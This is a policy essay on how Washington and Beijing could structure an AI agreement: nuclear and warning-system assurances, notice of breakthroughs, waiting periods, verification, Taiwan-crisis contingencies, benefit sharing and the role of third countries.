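On 1 December Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, said the United States was "not pursuing the strangulation of China" or regime change. He also insisted on a "favorable balance of power" in the Indo-Pacific, The Korea Times reported. Chinese officials will welcome the reassurance, but they could read the insistence on a favorable balance as a reason for Washington to use any advantage it gets.

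Suppose that in 2028 an American laboratory builds a model that can run a research programme by itself and find flaws in Chinese military networks. Colby's assurance would do little to reassure China, because the US government would have just gained the power to break it. China would need some protection that didn't depend on American goodwill. Its nuclear deterrent is the obvious one, so the two governments could promise in advance not to use AI to disable each other's nuclear forces or warning systems. The promise would be hard to verify, but both armed forces would learn from it which preparations the other would find most threatening.

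Washington could also tell Beijing about the breakthrough and announce a waiting period before anyone used the model for military work or to build a successor. Telling Beijing would show Chinese spies where to look, so the laboratory would have to secure the model's weights first. Saying nothing might be worse if the news leaked, because Chinese leaders would have to guess what else Washington was hiding. Beijing would owe Washington the same notice if DeepSeek made the breakthrough first.

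### Obligations of equal weight

The same rule can burden one country much more than the other. A ban on publishing the weights of dangerous models would mostly restrict Chinese companies, while a limit on using new models for AI research would mostly restrict American ones.

The hard case is a Chinese company that wants to publish the weights of a model as good at hacking as one an American company already sells online. American officials would object that nobody can recall published weights, and Chinese officials would answer that Americans were already making money from the same ability. A rule requiring both companies to prevent ordinary users from getting working attacks from a model could still favor the American company. It could comply by monitoring its customers, whereas the Chinese company might have to give up publishing.

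Beijing would therefore need something in return, and a waiting period before American companies let a new model work on its successor would be a reasonable trade. It would restrain the United States in the activity Amodei thinks most dangerous, where it is ahead. But American compliance would be harder to verify, because outsiders can't see when a company first let a model do this work, while anyone can see whether a Chinese company has published its weights. Evaluators embedded in American laboratories could check the dates, if China accepted their word.

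### Tariffs and elections

Because the AI dialogue is part of the trade talks, it could end when the trade truce does in January. The two governments could protect the AI work with a separate text and permanent contacts outside the trade ministries. American and Soviet naval officers kept up their talks on incidents at sea after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. China has been less willing to keep such talks separate from other disputes. In 2022 it suspended climate talks with the United States over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

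Fully separating the AI talks from the trade talks isn't realistic, because chips belong to both. But the two governments could agree that no trade dispute would stop the incident line or the meetings of technical staff. Bessent and He Lifeng could still use the trade talks to settle questions that need their authority.

A change of leaders is harder to plan for. The American president who takes office in January 2029 might have promised to scrap Trump's deal with Xi, much as Trump left the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018, three years after Barack Obama's government negotiated it. Xi has no fixed term, but his successor might be just as keen to disown a concession to Washington. A formal treaty would need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate and might still not last, since Trump also withdrew from the INF Treaty. Duties that each country had written into its own law would probably survive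 longer, because a president can't repeal a statute alone. Requiring a year's notice before withdrawal would give the other country time to adjust.

### Breaches during a Taiwan crisis

Liu Chong's graded levels for accidents could also apply to broken promises. If questions and repeated checks didn't settle the matter, a government could suspend a particular benefit, such as a licence to rent chips. It would leave the agreement only if the other government refused to correct a serious breach.

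These steps take time, which the two governments might not have if China blockaded Taiwan. If American satellites then spotted an undeclared data centre in Inner Mongolia using far more electricity than before, Washington would suspect preparations for war, and Beijing would be unlikely to invite inspectors. Limits on the pace of AI development would probably collapse, since each country would want to use every chip it had.

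The arrangement should therefore allow a government to suspend the limits on pace while keeping the incident line, the rule on nuclear launches and the promise not to interfere with each other's warning systems. Those three would matter most during a blockade. The governments should put this in writing beforehand, because a leader who wanted to show anger would be tempted to suspend everything at once.

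### Sharing the benefits

A country that expects to gain from AI even if it comes second has less reason to race. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. If an American model designed an effective drug for liver cancer, which kills more people in China than anywhere else, Washington could promise not to restrict the drug's sale there, and Beijing could promise the same for Chinese discoveries.

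Sharing an AI model would be much riskier than sharing the drugs it helps design, because a model that can design medicines may also be able to design poisons. Governments made a comparable mistake with nuclear power. Canada gave India a research reactor for peaceful purposes, and India used plutonium from it in its 1974 nuclear test. Drugs, fixes for software flaws and safety research results would be better to share than model weights or chips.

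Sharing the benefits of AI would not settle who gets rich. If AI made the American economy grow several times as fast as the Chinese one, cheap medicine would not make Beijing feel secure, and Congress would never vote to share the profits. Benefit-sharing can make second place more bearable, but it has to come with the military assurances.

### Third countries

Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, asks whether the rest of the world can have a say if two powers set the pace. China's official answer is that the United Nations should be the main channel for AI governance. Guo said this on 28 September, adding that China was also willing to keep talking to the United States, according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). In 2025 China also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, to help developing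 countries get access to the technology. Washington is unlikely to join a body that Beijing designed and would host.

The UN General Assembly set up a 40-member scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI in August 2025. The United States voted against the panel's membership the following February, and Trump's opposition to "globalist" regulation rules out giving either body any power over American companies. The panel could still be useful. If Washington and Beijing gave it their agreed definitions and the results of their drills, other governments could adopt the same methods, and scientists from countries with less at stake could criticize them.

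Some allies have more leverage because a chip register would need their cooperation. Companies in Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan make the chips, the machines that produce them, the memory and many of the materials. These governments have already accepted losses to support American export controls. They would resent learning from a summit statement that Washington had traded the controls away.

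Taiwan has the most to fear from talks on the pace of AI development, because Beijing could offer to slow its AI programme if Washington reduced arms sales to Taiwan or declared its opposition to Taiwanese independence. An American president worried about superintelligence might be tempted to accept. But China could return to its earlier pace within weeks, while Taiwan might never regain the support it had lost. Washington should rule out that trade before it discusses pace with Beijing, and tell Taipei that it has done so.

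Other countries might not need to join at first, because companies in the United States and China build most of the strongest models. But if the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling, developers in France, India or the Gulf will be able to build models that the two governments had agreed to delay. They will have little reason to respect limits they had no part in writing. Washington and Beijing should therefore invite these countries to help revise the terms within two or three years.
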